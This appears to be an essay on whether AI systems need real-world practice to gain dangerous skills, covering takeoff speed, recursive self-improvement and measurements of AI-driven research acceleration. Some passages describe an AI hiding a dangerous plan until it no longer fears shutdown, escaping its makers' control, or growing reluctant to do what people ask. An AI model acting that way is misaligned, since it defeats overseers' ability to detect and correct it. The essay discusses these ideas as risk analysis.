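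To judge how dangerous a machine is, we need to know what it can do, not whether it "knows how" to do it in the philosophers' sense. A reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suggests that many people may have confused knowing how to do something with being able to do it. For example, Hannah can digest food, but Stanley and Williamson deny that she knows how to digest it. Similarly, if a machine empties a bank's accounts, the bank loses the same amount of money whether or not philosophers would say the machine knew how.

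But the sceptic does need to show that a machine can acquire the missing ability only by practising the task itself and failing at it, which neither side of the dispute tries to prove. Ryle thought that people learn methods through exercises, with the help of criticism and examples. His regress shows at most that facts alone are not enough. It does not establish how many exercises a learner needs, or whether one learner could simply receive another's skill. If Pavese's comparison is right, practical knowledge might even be easy to pass between machines, since programs are easy to copy. So whether machines can simulate or share their practice matters much more to the sceptic than how knowing-how is defined.

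### The LessWrong argument

A LessWrong post from January 2025 applies the skill-based view to superintelligence. Its author argues in four steps that even a superintelligent system will make mistakes.

The author defines intelligence as generalised knowing-how, the ability to act successfully across many kinds of task. On this definition, facts matter because they help someone act. A commenter asked whether reading reduces the number of failures a learner needs, since otherwise schools and books would be worthless. The author agreed that it does, and added that people mostly produced the theoretical knowledge in those books by trying things and writing down what happened.

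The author next argues that a system gains knowing-how by acting and failing. Books can spare a learner the failures that other people have already recorded. But the author thinks a superintelligence that tries something radically new will have no existing knowledge to help it.

He then argues that there is always a harder task. A system that had mastered everything people do could attempt things nobody has done, and it would be a beginner at those. Greater ability would let it try harder things, but there would always be some it could get wrong.

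The last step addresses the obvious objection that the system could practise in simulation. The author replies that there are limits to how well skill at simulated tasks generalises to real ones. A flight simulator, for example, is only as good as its designers' understanding of how aircraft behave, and for a radically new task, designers may lack that understanding.

He concludes from these steps that there is an "incompetence gap" between what a system attempts and what it can do reliably. The gap can be wide for long projects. If a project has 50 steps that must all succeed, and the system gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, the whole project succeeds only about 60 per cent of the time (0.99^50). The system could close the gap by attempting only what it had already mastered, but then it would stop improving. He suspects that a system aware of this danger might become cautious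 and reluctant to do some of what people ask.

A highly capable AI might also fail to recognize its own weaknesses. In another LessWrong discussion, a user argued that such an AI could be bad at learning from its mistakes, because the most successful people are mostly not the ones whose confidence best matches how often they are right. An overconfident system would attempt more than it should, and so would people who trusted it too much.

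The argument is fairly convincing but limited. Nothing finite can be reliable at every possible task, so some gap almost certainly exists. But the argument gives no reason to expect the gap to begin anywhere near human ability. Its weakest step is the claim that existing knowledge cannot help with anything radically new. The same commenter thought that existing records might contain enough information to work out how to do many things nobody has tried. If so, a task could be new to humanity without requiring new experiments, and the argument does not rule this out.

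### How training fits the view

The way developers build AI systems gives the skill-based view considerable support. A neural network is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turn an input into an output. To train a language model, developers feed it a passage of text and have it assign a probability to each word (strictly, each word fragment) that might come next. They usually measure the error as −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next word.

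Suppose the passage is "London is the capital of" and the next word is "England". If the model gives "England" a probability of 0.2, its error is about 1.61. If it gives 0.8, the error is about 0.22. The training program calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the error, then adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text.

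A language model learns facts as a by-product of learning to predict text. It becomes able to complete sentences about London because the parameters that do so produce smaller errors, not because someone wrote "London is in England" into a table for it to look up. This fits Ryle's claim that knowing-that depends on knowing-how.

Developers then usually add reinforcement learning. For example, the model might try to repair a faulty program, and an automatic test checks whether the repair works. The training program then changes the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. This is close to literally acting and failing.

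But the same facts weaken the intuition about swimming. Training a language model on text is a form of practice, because the model makes an enormous number of predictions and its parameters change in response to the errors. The sceptic can fairly answer that predicting text about surgery is not performing surgery. How much predicting text about a task helps with performing it is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs a great deal between tasks. Writing software consists largely of producing text that a computer can check, so this kind of practice is close to the job itself. Surgery also requires hands, and the feedback is slower.

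Ryle also distinguished skill from drilled habit. A trainer can drill a circus seal to perform complicated tricks, but the seal does not learn to judge its own performance. A recruit who learns to read maps can notice and correct his mistakes, and he can use a map he has never seen. A sceptic might accept that machines practise but still think they are like the seal. Testing this requires tasks the machine could not have prepared for.

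### Chollet's definition of intelligence

The AI researcher François Chollet built a definition of intelligence around such tests in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defined a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over a range of tasks, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how different the new tasks were from those it had already met.

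In Chollet's illustration, two systems start with similar knowledge and get a similar amount of practice on tasks that nobody specified in advance. The more intelligent system is the one that ends up with greater skill, which he considers only the output of intelligence. Chollet insisted on controlling for experience because developers can increase a system's skill by giving it more practice. With unlimited practice, a system could become excellent at a set of tasks while remaining almost unable to cope with anything else.

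One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" reduces to efficiency at acquiring skills. But the speaker finds it hard to deny that such efficiency is one sign of intelligence, and the argument about risk requires only that weaker claim.

Chollet's definition helps the sceptic in one way. High scores on familiar tasks may reflect extensive practice, so they are weak evidence that a system could quickly master unfamiliar ones. Someone who infers from exam results that an AI could take over the world has not addressed whether it can learn that way.

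It also creates two problems for anyone who finds the skill-based view reassuring. First, the harm a system can do depends on its skill, however inefficiently it acquired that skill. A machine that needed a million times as much practice as a person to become an expert hacker would still be an expert hacker. Second, on Chollet's definition, a more intelligent system needs less practice to reach a given level of skill. If a superintelligence is far better than people at learning, the need for practice will slow it down much less than it slows a human beginner. So a sceptic who expects the need for practice to hold back a superintelligence has to show that some dangerous tasks would take many real attempts however good the learner was.

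### No instant omnipotence, visible failures, or low risk?

People use the skill-based view to argue that no AI will suddenly become able to do everything, that failures will give people warning before a disaster, and that the risk is low. The evidence is much stronger for some of these conclusions than for others.

The case against instant omnipotence is the best of the three. If abilities come from practice and there is always a harder task, no system can become good at everything at once. This is a fair criticism of stories in which a machine reads the internet overnight and can then do anything. But a system could still become much better than people at many important tasks, and the argument does not show how long that would take. Even a week of practice might be too short for anyone to respond. Estimates of how long it would take depend on how quickly machines can practise and how quickly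 skill turns into power over people.

The hope that we will get a warning before a catastrophe depends on several more assumptions. It has some support, because systems that learn by failing should fail often, and some of their failures have already been public. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, for example, people discovered dangerous behaviour before it caused a catastrophe. The LessWrong post also predicts plenty of such cases. It doubts that an AI will go quietly from below human ability to near-omnipotence, because companies will keep releasing products that are impressive and useful but also "screw a lot of things up".

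He is much less hopeful about what happens afterwards. He does not believe that people will be able to recognise a superintelligence's errors. He also agreed completely with a commenter who described how early warnings could make people less careful. Developers would find and fix failures, because a more reliable product is more useful, until only the failures that nobody could anticipate or fix remained. Each year without a disaster would seem to confirm that the systems were safe. The commenter added that an AI might put off a dangerous plan for as long as it expected a visible failure to get it shut down or altered. In that case, people could learn very little from the lack of failed attempts.

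An obvious failure helps only if people respond sensibly. In *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), Kendiukhov warns that humanity's response may be "extremely incompetent" and cites the AI field's own record on safety. He thinks the community has put too little effort into exploring such failures. If he is right about the response, a system would need less skill to do enormous harm, because people would leave more weaknesses unprotected. Early failures are therefore a reason to hope for a warning, but not to rely on getting one.

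Errors do not show that the risk is low, because a system can make mistakes and still be far more capable than its opponents. A commenter on the LessWrong post gave the example of Andrew Wiles, whose first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem contained an error. Mistakes at that level would not help chimpanzees in a conflict with people. The risk depends on whether a machine is reliable enough at the particular tasks that would give it an advantage, and those tasks may be well below the limit of its ability.

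Low reliability is also less protective when a system can try again. If a harmful plan works 5 per cent of the time, a system that makes 50 independent attempts has about a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. This assumes that no failed attempt leads people to stop the next one. If people always stopped the system after its first failure, the chance would remain at 5 per cent. The sceptic's reassurance therefore depends on people detecting and responding to failures, an assumption that looked doubtful above.

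Mistakes can also cause a disaster. In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, largely because they had not realised how much one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The designers were among the world's leading experts, but they were working at the limits of human knowledge. A superintelligence attempting something beyond human science could be in the same position with much more powerful technology. This danger exists even if the machine's goals are good, so making its goals match its developers' would not remove it.

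The LessWrong post also draws this conclusion. It argues that a superintelligence would be able to dominate people through competence and might also kill them by accident while experimenting with very advanced physics. It grants that fallibility slightly lowers the risk of deliberate killing, since a hostile plan might go wrong and leave people alive. In its view this benefit would not last, because wiping out humanity would soon be well within such a system's ability. The post does not estimate how likely a catastrophic accident is, so its argument cannot settle how large the total risk would be. When a commenter took the post as a case for AI being less dangerous, the author replied that he had meant the opposite and added a footnote saying so.

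## Can a machine get its practice by simulation, copying or reasoning?

The skill-based view is reassuring only if a machine has to practise as people do, slowly and in the real world. People who take the risk seriously think a machine could avoid much of this by studying records of other people's practice, working out by reasoning what people had to learn from experiments, or rehearsing in a simulation. Once one machine had a skill, its owner could copy the skill to thousands of others. All of this already happens to some extent, but the two sides disagree about how far it can go and whether it covers the skills a machine would need to do serious harm.

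### Learning from other people's failures

Existing records may already hold the answers to unsolved problems, as a commenter on the LessWrong post about the "incompetence gap" suggested. For example, in 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson proposed fish oil as a treatment for Raynaud's syndrome, in which the fingers lose their blood supply in the cold. He did no experiment of his own, but combined two sets of medical papers. Some reported that people with Raynaud's tend to have unusually thick blood, and others reported that fish oil makes blood flow more easily. A language model has read far more of the literature than any researcher, so it might find many more such connections. But Swanson's idea was only a hypothesis until doctors gave fish oil to patients.

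How much a machine can learn by copying people depends on what they recorded. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that for most tasks people have recorded descriptions and advice, but not the steps of the task itself. Software is an exception, because programmers share their code online. No similar record exists for raising money from investors or negotiating with an armed group. Reed compares training a model on writing about such tasks to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

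Many people expect future systems to need much less data than today's. Reed replies that if a task has left no records, a system that learns a thousand times as much from each record still learns nothing. That is true, but most tasks have left some records. Memoirs, court files and leaked emails preserve parts of past negotiations, and a good learner can apply skills from related tasks. Reed is more convincing about work where the useful details are private, or where nobody has put them into words.

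### What reasoning can get from a little data

Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) is a well-known argument that a superintelligence would need very little data. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, people notice stars changing brightness, one every second. The changes form a message of about four million bits, which takes a month and a half to arrive and encodes a single picture of another universe. Two more pictures follow at ten-year intervals, and by the time the last one arrives, physicists have a fairly good theory of how objects in that universe move.

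The people in the story stand for an AI, and the senders of the message stand for its makers. The senders are rather stupid and very slow. Three of their days last half a billion years for the people studying them, who use the time to escape the senders' control.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though it might still prefer Newton's theory.

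Yudkowsky accepts that a given amount of data limits what anyone can learn from it. On average, one bit can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. Twenty bits could therefore narrow a million equally likely theories down to about one, and a photograph contains millions of bits. He complains that people hear there is a limit and assume it must be close to what humans achieve.

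The limit, however, describes an ideal case in which every bit helps to answer the question. As Yudkowsky acknowledges, a bit unconnected to a quantity gives no information about it. The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal uses this point to reply in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). Two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force billions of times weaker than a gentle breeze. On a video they fall side by side without visibly moving closer, which looks like evidence against masses attracting each other. To arrive at Newton's theory, the system would have to suppose that something unimaginably heavy lay out of view. It would be simpler to suppose that the ground pulls on everything equally.

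Telling Einstein's theory from Newton's is harder still. One of the main pieces of evidence was a drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century, which astronomers found only after long, careful observation. titotal also tricked readers, who had been wondering what a superintelligence could deduce from pictures of an apple and some grass. Both pictures were computer graphics, made by software that contained neither theory.

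Some readers objected that Yudkowsky had claimed only that the system would consider general relativity. One thought a superintelligence might find the theory about as simple as Newton's. This may well be right, but thinking of a theory is much easier than finding out whether it is true, which anyone who wants to build something with it needs to know.

A brilliant enough thinker in 1850 might have suspected from the dark lines in the spectrum of sunlight that physicists were missing something about matter. With enough thought, they could have invented many possible theories, perhaps including the right one, but they would have had no way to identify it, because the measurements that led to quantum theory did not exist yet. Max Planck found his radiation formula in October 1900, after Heinrich Rubens told him about new measurements of heat radiation that did not fit the accepted formula.

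Even the people in Yudkowsky's story rely on experiments. They read the senders' physics papers and learn far more from the results than the senders had, and they get laboratories in the senders' world to make proteins for them. The story is good support for the claim that a better reasoner needs fewer experiments, but much weaker support for the claim that it needs none.

### When the equations are known but the sums are too long

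titotal admits that a real AI could look up general relativity on the internet. But knowing the laws of physics is different from being able to calculate what they imply, and titotal's own field provides an example.

The band gap of a material is a range of energies that its electrons cannot have. It determines the colour of an LED. In principle, physicists could calculate it exactly from the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics. But every electron affects every other, so on a grid with *K* points in each of three directions, describing *N* electrons takes about *K*^(3*N*) numbers. For the 28 electrons in one unit of table salt, with ten points in each direction, that is 10^84 numbers. The observable universe has roughly 10^80 atoms, so no computer could store them all.

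Physicists therefore use approximations. Simulating ten times as many electrons takes about a thousand times as long with one fast method and ten thousand times as long with a more accurate one. On titotal's figures, a supercomputer that needs a minute to run the fast method on 100 electrons would need 19,000 years to run the accurate one on 10,000. Even the accurate method gets the band gap of diamond wrong by about 8 per cent.

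titotal concludes that an AI trying to invent a powerful new technology would have to test things. Tests take time, they sometimes fail, and people might notice them.

An obvious counterexample is AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. Calculating the shape exactly would also be hopeless, but Google's AI laboratory DeepMind trained AlphaFold to find a shortcut that is often very accurate. titotal replied that a shortcut for one problem is no evidence of a shortcut for a different one. AlphaFold also shows how much a machine can learn from old experiments, but it still needed those experiments. It learned from more than 100,000 protein structures that biologists had spent decades measuring.

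A better objection is that an AI does not have to solve the problem titotal chose. One commenter compared this to computer security, where an attacker can sometimes learn the key to a theoretically unbreakable code by timing the computer that uses it. Similarly, an AI that could not design a new weapon from the equations could use one that people already have. Another commenter pointed out that Magnus Carlsen does not play perfect chess, but most people should still expect to lose to him. titotal's argument is strong against plans that need entirely new physics or chemistry to work the first time, but it has little bearing on plans that use known methods.

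### Practice inside a computer

Machines can get an enormous amount of practice when a computer can represent the whole task. Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *Knowledge, Reasoning, and Superintelligence*, describes a loop in which a system uses what it knows to think, and its thinking produces new knowledge. DeepMind's board-game program AlphaZero is the clearest case:

1. A neural network looks at a position and estimates which moves are promising and who will win.
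2. A search program uses these estimates to explore what might happen next, and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice.
3. The program plays whole games against itself in this way, and the rules determine the winner.
4. The training program adjusts the network to bring its estimates closer to the moves the search chose and to the actual results.
5. The improved network plays the next round of games.

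AlphaZero started with only the rules, whereas an earlier program, AlphaGo, had started with a collection of games by human experts. In 2017 AlphaZero played about 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours. It then played 100 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, winning 28 and drawing the rest. AlphaZero learned by acting and failing, as the skill-based view requires, but it got more practice in those nine hours than a person could get in a lifetime.

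Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code works in a similar way, because a program can check the model's attempts. The model only has to succeed occasionally to learn. If it solves a problem once in every 1,000 tries on average, it has a 63 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 1,000 tries. DeepMind's AlphaProof trained on proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. AlphaProof and a geometry program together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

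*Limits to Learning*, an essay on LessWrong, warns against generalising from such cases. People invented Go, so a simulation of it is the game itself, and a program can play itself forever. A simulation of anything else leaves things out. In early 2025, Cotton-Barratt thought that language models were already close to completing the same loop as AlphaZero, but that unclear feedback and the huge range of things they could try were holding them back.

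Readers of Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* argued at length about how much a simulation can leave out. The article argues that a million fast AIs could design a rocket very quickly, but that somebody would still have to build and test it. Nobody can simulate a rocket atom by atom, so the designers have to simplify, and only a real launch will show whether they simplified correctly. The real rocket may also differ from the simulated one, for instance because a supplier gave the wrong specifications for a part.

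A reader replied in the comments on Understanding AI that engineers simulate a new skyscraper design and get it right the first time, rather than learning by watching prototypes fall down. The reader added that a superintelligence could still need some tests, as long as it needed few enough to stay ahead of people.

Engineers can trust a simulation of a skyscraper because thousands of earlier buildings have tested its assumptions, but a rocket with a new kind of engine has no such history. So the case for real tests is strongest when a machine attempts something new, which is also where the LessWrong post located its incompetence gap.

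A commenter on that post gave a reason to expect simulations to work in conditions nobody has tried. A simulated gas may contain millions of atoms, but they all follow the same few rules, so a scientist has only a few numbers to measure. If the rules are right, they should hold in new conditions too. The commenter imagined a superintelligence working up from atoms to molecules, cells, people and eventually the world. But titotal's problem returns at each level. The full calculation is too long, so the machine has to approximate, and it needs data to tell whether the approximation is accurate.

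People may be the hardest thing to simulate. Reed argues that some data does not exist until a machine acts in the world. For example, there may be no data on what customers would pay for a new product until they decide whether to buy it. He compares this to playing Twilight Imperium, a board game that lasts about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning his strategy and finds within minutes that the other players have made it useless.

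He also worries that an AI improving itself in isolation would get better at tests without getting better at the work. For example, he reports that the maintainers of software projects would reject almost half of the code changes that passed a popular benchmark's automatic grading.

Reed doesn't think any of this makes superintelligence impossible. He thinks AI companies will have to get the missing practice by putting their systems to work throughout the economy. They are already trying to do that, so he has given a reason to expect a slower and more visible route to superintelligence.

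### Copying a skill to every machine

A machine's skill is stored in its parameters, so anyone who copies them copies the skill, whereas a surgeon's students have to spend years acquiring their own. Machines can also pool their practice. Many copies attempt a task separately, and the training program combines the lessons from all their attempts into one set of adjustments to the parameters, which every copy receives.

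Suppose 1,000 copies practise a skill and pool their experience perfectly. In ten hours they gather 10,000 hours of practice, which would take a person about five years of full-time work. Real pooling would be less efficient, because copies that start together make many of the same beginner's mistakes. But even if nine-tenths of the practice were wasted, the copies would need only about four days to gather 10,000 useful hours.

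Pooling is much less useful when one experiment depends on another. Suppose a new material requires eight experiments of six months each, and nobody can design the next one until the previous result is in. The work would take four years whether there were a thousand copies or a million.

The machines could shorten this in two ways. If they reasoned well enough to need only three experiments, they would finish in eighteen months. They could also run every possible follow-up at the same time, so that the whole programme took six months. This would require 255 experiments if each had two possible results, and more than eleven million if each had ten. It would work only if the later experiments did not use material produced by the earlier ones, such as a cell culture.

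Sceptics draw a different argument from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who claims in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans owe their success less to individual cleverness than to know-how that societies build up over generations. One of his examples is manioc, a root that contains cyanide. The Tukanoan people of the Colombian Amazon make it safe by scraping, grating, washing and boiling it over several days. A cook does not need to know why each step matters. Someone who skipped a step might not notice anything wrong for years, because the poison builds up slowly.

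*Limits to Learning* applies this to AI. It cites Arctic explorers who were no less intelligent than the Inuit but starved because they did not know how the Inuit hunted and kept warm. It asks whether readers would rather have an IQ of 200 or immediate access to every research paper of the next fifty years. The paper argues that a single superintelligence that tried to take over the world would lack the know-how, and would have to fail conspicuously while acquiring it. It even claims that individual humans are hardly more intelligent than individual chimpanzees, which is difficult to believe and more than its argument needs.

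Henrich's evidence is less reassuring than it first appears, because machines can avoid a loss that slowed human culture. People lose some know-how each time they pass it on by showing and telling. Machines can copy files without loss, so a population of them could build up a shared culture far more quickly than people did. *Limits to Learning* acknowledges this and considers large groups of AIs the main threat. Written knowledge can also replace some inherited practice. For example, a chemist who has read about cyanide can test for it without waiting years for people to fall ill.

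Undocumented know-how inside organisations is a bigger obstacle. According to the Understanding AI article, the information needed for a job is often scattered across a whole company or industry, and workers could not put some of it into words. A machine would have to work there to pick it up, but only one would need to, since the rest could copy what it learned.

### What the tests show

METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, the length of task the model can complete half the time, where length means how long a skilled person would take. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. A later correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to a fifth. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or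 more. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

This is impressive evidence against the idea that models can only recite. Long tasks involve many steps that depend on each other, and a model has to correct its mistakes to finish them. But a 50 per cent success rate is a low standard of reliability. If the chance of failure were the same in every hour, a model that completed half of its 16-hour tasks would be 99 per cent reliable only on tasks of about 14 minutes. Models also get the most practice on tasks like METR's, which come mostly from software and related fields and which a program can usually score.

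François Chollet and the ARC Prize Foundation designed the ARC-AGI tests to reduce the advantage of practice, following Chollet's view that intelligence is efficiency at acquiring new skills. In ARC-AGI-2, the model gets a few examples of one pattern of coloured squares turning into another and has to work out the rule. Leading models scored below 10 per cent when the test came out in March 2025. In February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6 per cent.

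ARC-AGI-3 is closer to the skill-based view, because the model has to learn by acting. It consists of small games with no instructions. The player must discover the rules and the goal by experimenting, and the score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. The foundation reports that people can solve all the games. The best model score in the test's first weeks, in spring 2026, was about 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent in September. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with extra OpenAI features for managing what the model keeps in its working memory.

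The first score did not prove that machines cannot learn unfamiliar skills, as later results showed within six months. Those results also count somewhat against Reed, who wrote in May that he had seen no compelling evidence of this kind of training generalising well. They are not conclusive, because developers may have trained their models on similar games. The games also respond to every move immediately, and mistakes do no harm. Doing well at them is good evidence that a machine can learn quickly from quick feedback, but much weaker evidence about tasks where feedback takes months.

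Laboratory evidence gives the sceptic more support. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks like those involved in building a virus. One group could use language models, and the other had to rely on the internet. About four people (5.2 per cent) in the first group completed the whole series, compared with about five (6.6 per cent) in the second. The models did very well in written biology tests but did not make up for their users' lack of practice.

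But the trial used models from mid-2025, and so few people succeeded that it could easily have missed a modest benefit. More importantly, it tested human beginners. It is good evidence that advice alone does not turn a novice into a competent laboratory worker within a few weeks, but it cannot show what an expert would achieve with a newer model, or what an AI system could do if it controlled the equipment.

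Robots can practise physical tasks directly. In November 2025 the company Physical Intelligence described a robot model that learned from demonstrations, human corrections and its own attempts at jobs such as making espresso and folding laundry. The company says that learning from these attempts more than doubled the rate at which the model completed some of the hardest tasks. As a sceptic would expect, the model had to practise on real equipment and could go no faster than the equipment allowed. But the company can copy the trained model to any suitable robot.

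Learning after release works in a similar way. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, so it learns nothing lasting from a conversation, but the developer can use records of what happened to retrain it. In September 2025 Cursor, which makes a code editor, explained how it retrained its autocomplete model several times a day according to which suggestions programmers accepted. The new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and the acceptance rate rose by 28 per cent. This is the kind of practice that Reed thinks companies can get only through deployment. Cursor's example also shows how quickly a company can get it when a product has many users who respond within seconds.

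### Where practice is cheap

Risk proponents have the stronger case in software, formal mathematics and games, where attempts take few resources, a program can check most of them, and copies can pool the results. Hacking largely belongs in this group, because an attacker can often run the target's software privately, try thousands of attacks and see at once which work. Hacking a real organisation also involves details of its network and staff that no private copy would include, but models can learn much of the skill through the same kind of training that made them good at programming.

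Persuasion is harder to classify. Chatbots have an enormous number of conversations, and a company can quickly measure whether people agreed with something or clicked on it. But it would have to wait a year to learn whether they still trust the speaker after that long.

The sceptics' case is stronger in experimental biology, medicine and engineering with new materials. Cells take time to grow and diseases take time to develop, so a machine that thinks a thousand times faster still has to wait. The delay gives people more time and makes the machine's work more visible, but it isn't a permanent limit, and this advantage shrinks as machines learn to choose better experiments.

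In war and high politics, real attempts are rare, no two are alike, and opponents adapt, so a machine could get very little direct practice at seizing a country. But hardly any human has practised that either, or defending against a machine that tries. The shortage of practice would protect people only if it hindered the machine more than it hindered them.

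## Would greater skill give machines power over people, and how quickly?

AI research is one of the fields in which machines can easily get practice, because much of the work is writing code, running tests and comparing scores, and programs can do a lot of the checking. A machine that becomes good at this work can help build its own successor, so many people who take the risk seriously expect a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it within a few years or even months. Sceptics doubt that this would happen so fast. Some also doubt that a very clever machine would have much power unless people gave it that power.

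### How improvement could feed on itself

The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*, an Economist article republished by the Hindustan Times, describes the same loop, now usually called recursive self-improvement. One version of a model builds a second that is faster and more capable, the second builds a third, and human engineers never need to build another.

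Good's conclusion doesn't follow from his premise alone, because discoveries tend to get harder once researchers have made the easy ones. Suppose researchers take 12 months to double the efficiency of their algorithms, and each doubling makes the next one take 1.5 times as much work. If each doubling also makes research 1.2 times as fast, the next takes 15 months and the one after that nearly 19. Progress continues but slows. If each doubling instead makes research twice as fast, the next takes 9 months and the one after that less than 7. The times shrink so quickly that, on paper, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into four years. In reality some resource would run out first, but a great deal could happen before then.

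For progress to speed up by itself, then, each round of improvement has to help research more than it raises the difficulty of the next round. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, write the condition roughly like this:

(effect of A on new discoveries) + (effect of C on new discoveries) × (effect of A on C) > 1

*A* is algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when a developer needs less computing power to reach a given level of ability. *C* is the capability of the resulting AI. Each effect is an elasticity, meaning the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 per cent. The first term measures how much past discoveries directly help or hinder new ones, and in traditional industries it is well below 1. The product measures the AI's contribution, since better algorithms make a more capable AI, which then finds more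 improvements. If the first term and the product are both 0.4, the total is 0.8, and progress slows unless developers keep adding people or computing power. If AI becomes twice as useful to research, the product doubles to 0.8 and the total is 1.2.

Even then the acceleration might not last. If training a model involved two equally expensive processes and AI made one almost free, the total cost would only halve unless AI also improved the other. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" for this reason, and a shortage of human judgement, data or computing power for experiments could end a spurt.

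The acceleration might also be narrow. AI could become superb at improving algorithms, where a test quickly shows whether a change worked, without improving nearly as much at tasks with slow or unclear feedback. It would then be extraordinarily good at programming, and probably at hacking, but still mediocre at running an army. Cunningham and colleagues think the narrow gains could eventually spill over into harder tasks, but their condition can be met without that spillover.

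### Hanson, Yudkowsky and Christiano

Late in 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated takeoff on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought one project could find a few deep insights into how intelligence works, and that its system would then improve itself far past the rest of the world in weeks or hours. Much of his case came from human evolution. People's brains are only three or four times as large as chimpanzees', and evolution had just a few million years to produce the difference, yet people have been to the moon. He took this to mean that a modest improvement in design can bring an enormous gain in ability.

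Hanson thought ability came mostly from content, the many separate pieces of knowledge and technique that accumulate over time. No project could produce all of them alone, so each would do better to trade and copy improvements, and the whole economy would advance together. He asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company that plans to take over the world by building tools that help it build better tools. Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, had hoped for something similar in the 1960s, but although computers changed the world, his laboratory did not take it over.

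Hanson thought machine intelligence might make the world economy double every few months or even weeks. He and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether one system would get far ahead of everyone else. A few years later, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky identified the key issue as "returns on cognitive reinvestment", or how much ability a system gains by using what it has to improve itself. This is close to the condition above, so measurement could in principle settle part of the dispute.

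Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, made the best-known case for a gradual takeoff in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that before anyone builds an AI that transforms the world, somebody will probably have built a slightly worse one, which will already be very valuable. Companies will invest heavily in it, so the world will be changing fast well before superintelligence arrives. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, which is still much faster than today's growth, at which output takes more than twenty years to double.

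Christiano also responded to the comparison with chimpanzees. He argued that evolution had not been selecting apes for their ability to develop technology, so that ability could improve rapidly once it did. Developers try to make AI useful from the start, which leaves fewer overlooked improvements for a later system to make all at once.

Language models partly support each of the three views. Their ability came with an enormous quantity of content, as Hanson expected, and several companies have stayed close to one another in ability. But nobody had to assemble the content piece by piece. In 2008 Hanson admired Cyc, a project whose staff had spent more than twenty years entering common-sense knowledge by hand. One general learning method, applied to ordinary text, has gone far beyond Cyc, and a single model can now translate, write programs and prove theorems. That looks more like Yudkowsky's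 view, although it took vast amounts of hardware rather than a few people with an insight.

Christiano expected weaker, profitable models to precede stronger ones, and that pattern fits the period best. But Yudkowsky made the better forecast about the International Mathematical Olympiad. In early 2022 he gave a more than 16 per cent chance to an AI reaching gold-medal standard by 2025, while Christiano gave 8 per cent. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-level scores in July 2025. One forecast can't settle much, and neither can the record up to then, because models were doing very little AI research.

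### How strong the loop is now

Anthropic has begun to publish an index of how much of its own AI research Claude carries out. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. It did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured. Anthropic reported all these figures itself, drawing on internal records such as Slack messages and using its own models to make the ratings. Claude's share of the work could also rise without the research going much faster.

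Anthropic said in a public report in August that AI was accelerating its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company was less certain in a private version of the report. Its central estimate was just under 2, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above 2 plausible.

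METR sent researchers to Anthropic for eleven weeks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports their conclusion, published in November, that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The researchers were very uncertain, and thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. They were confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the speed-up, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it.

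METR did its own analysis, but the data came from Anthropic, and outsiders can't check most of it. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR's researchers had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder whose reply appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but said that publishing the details would risk giving other developers a roadmap for going faster.

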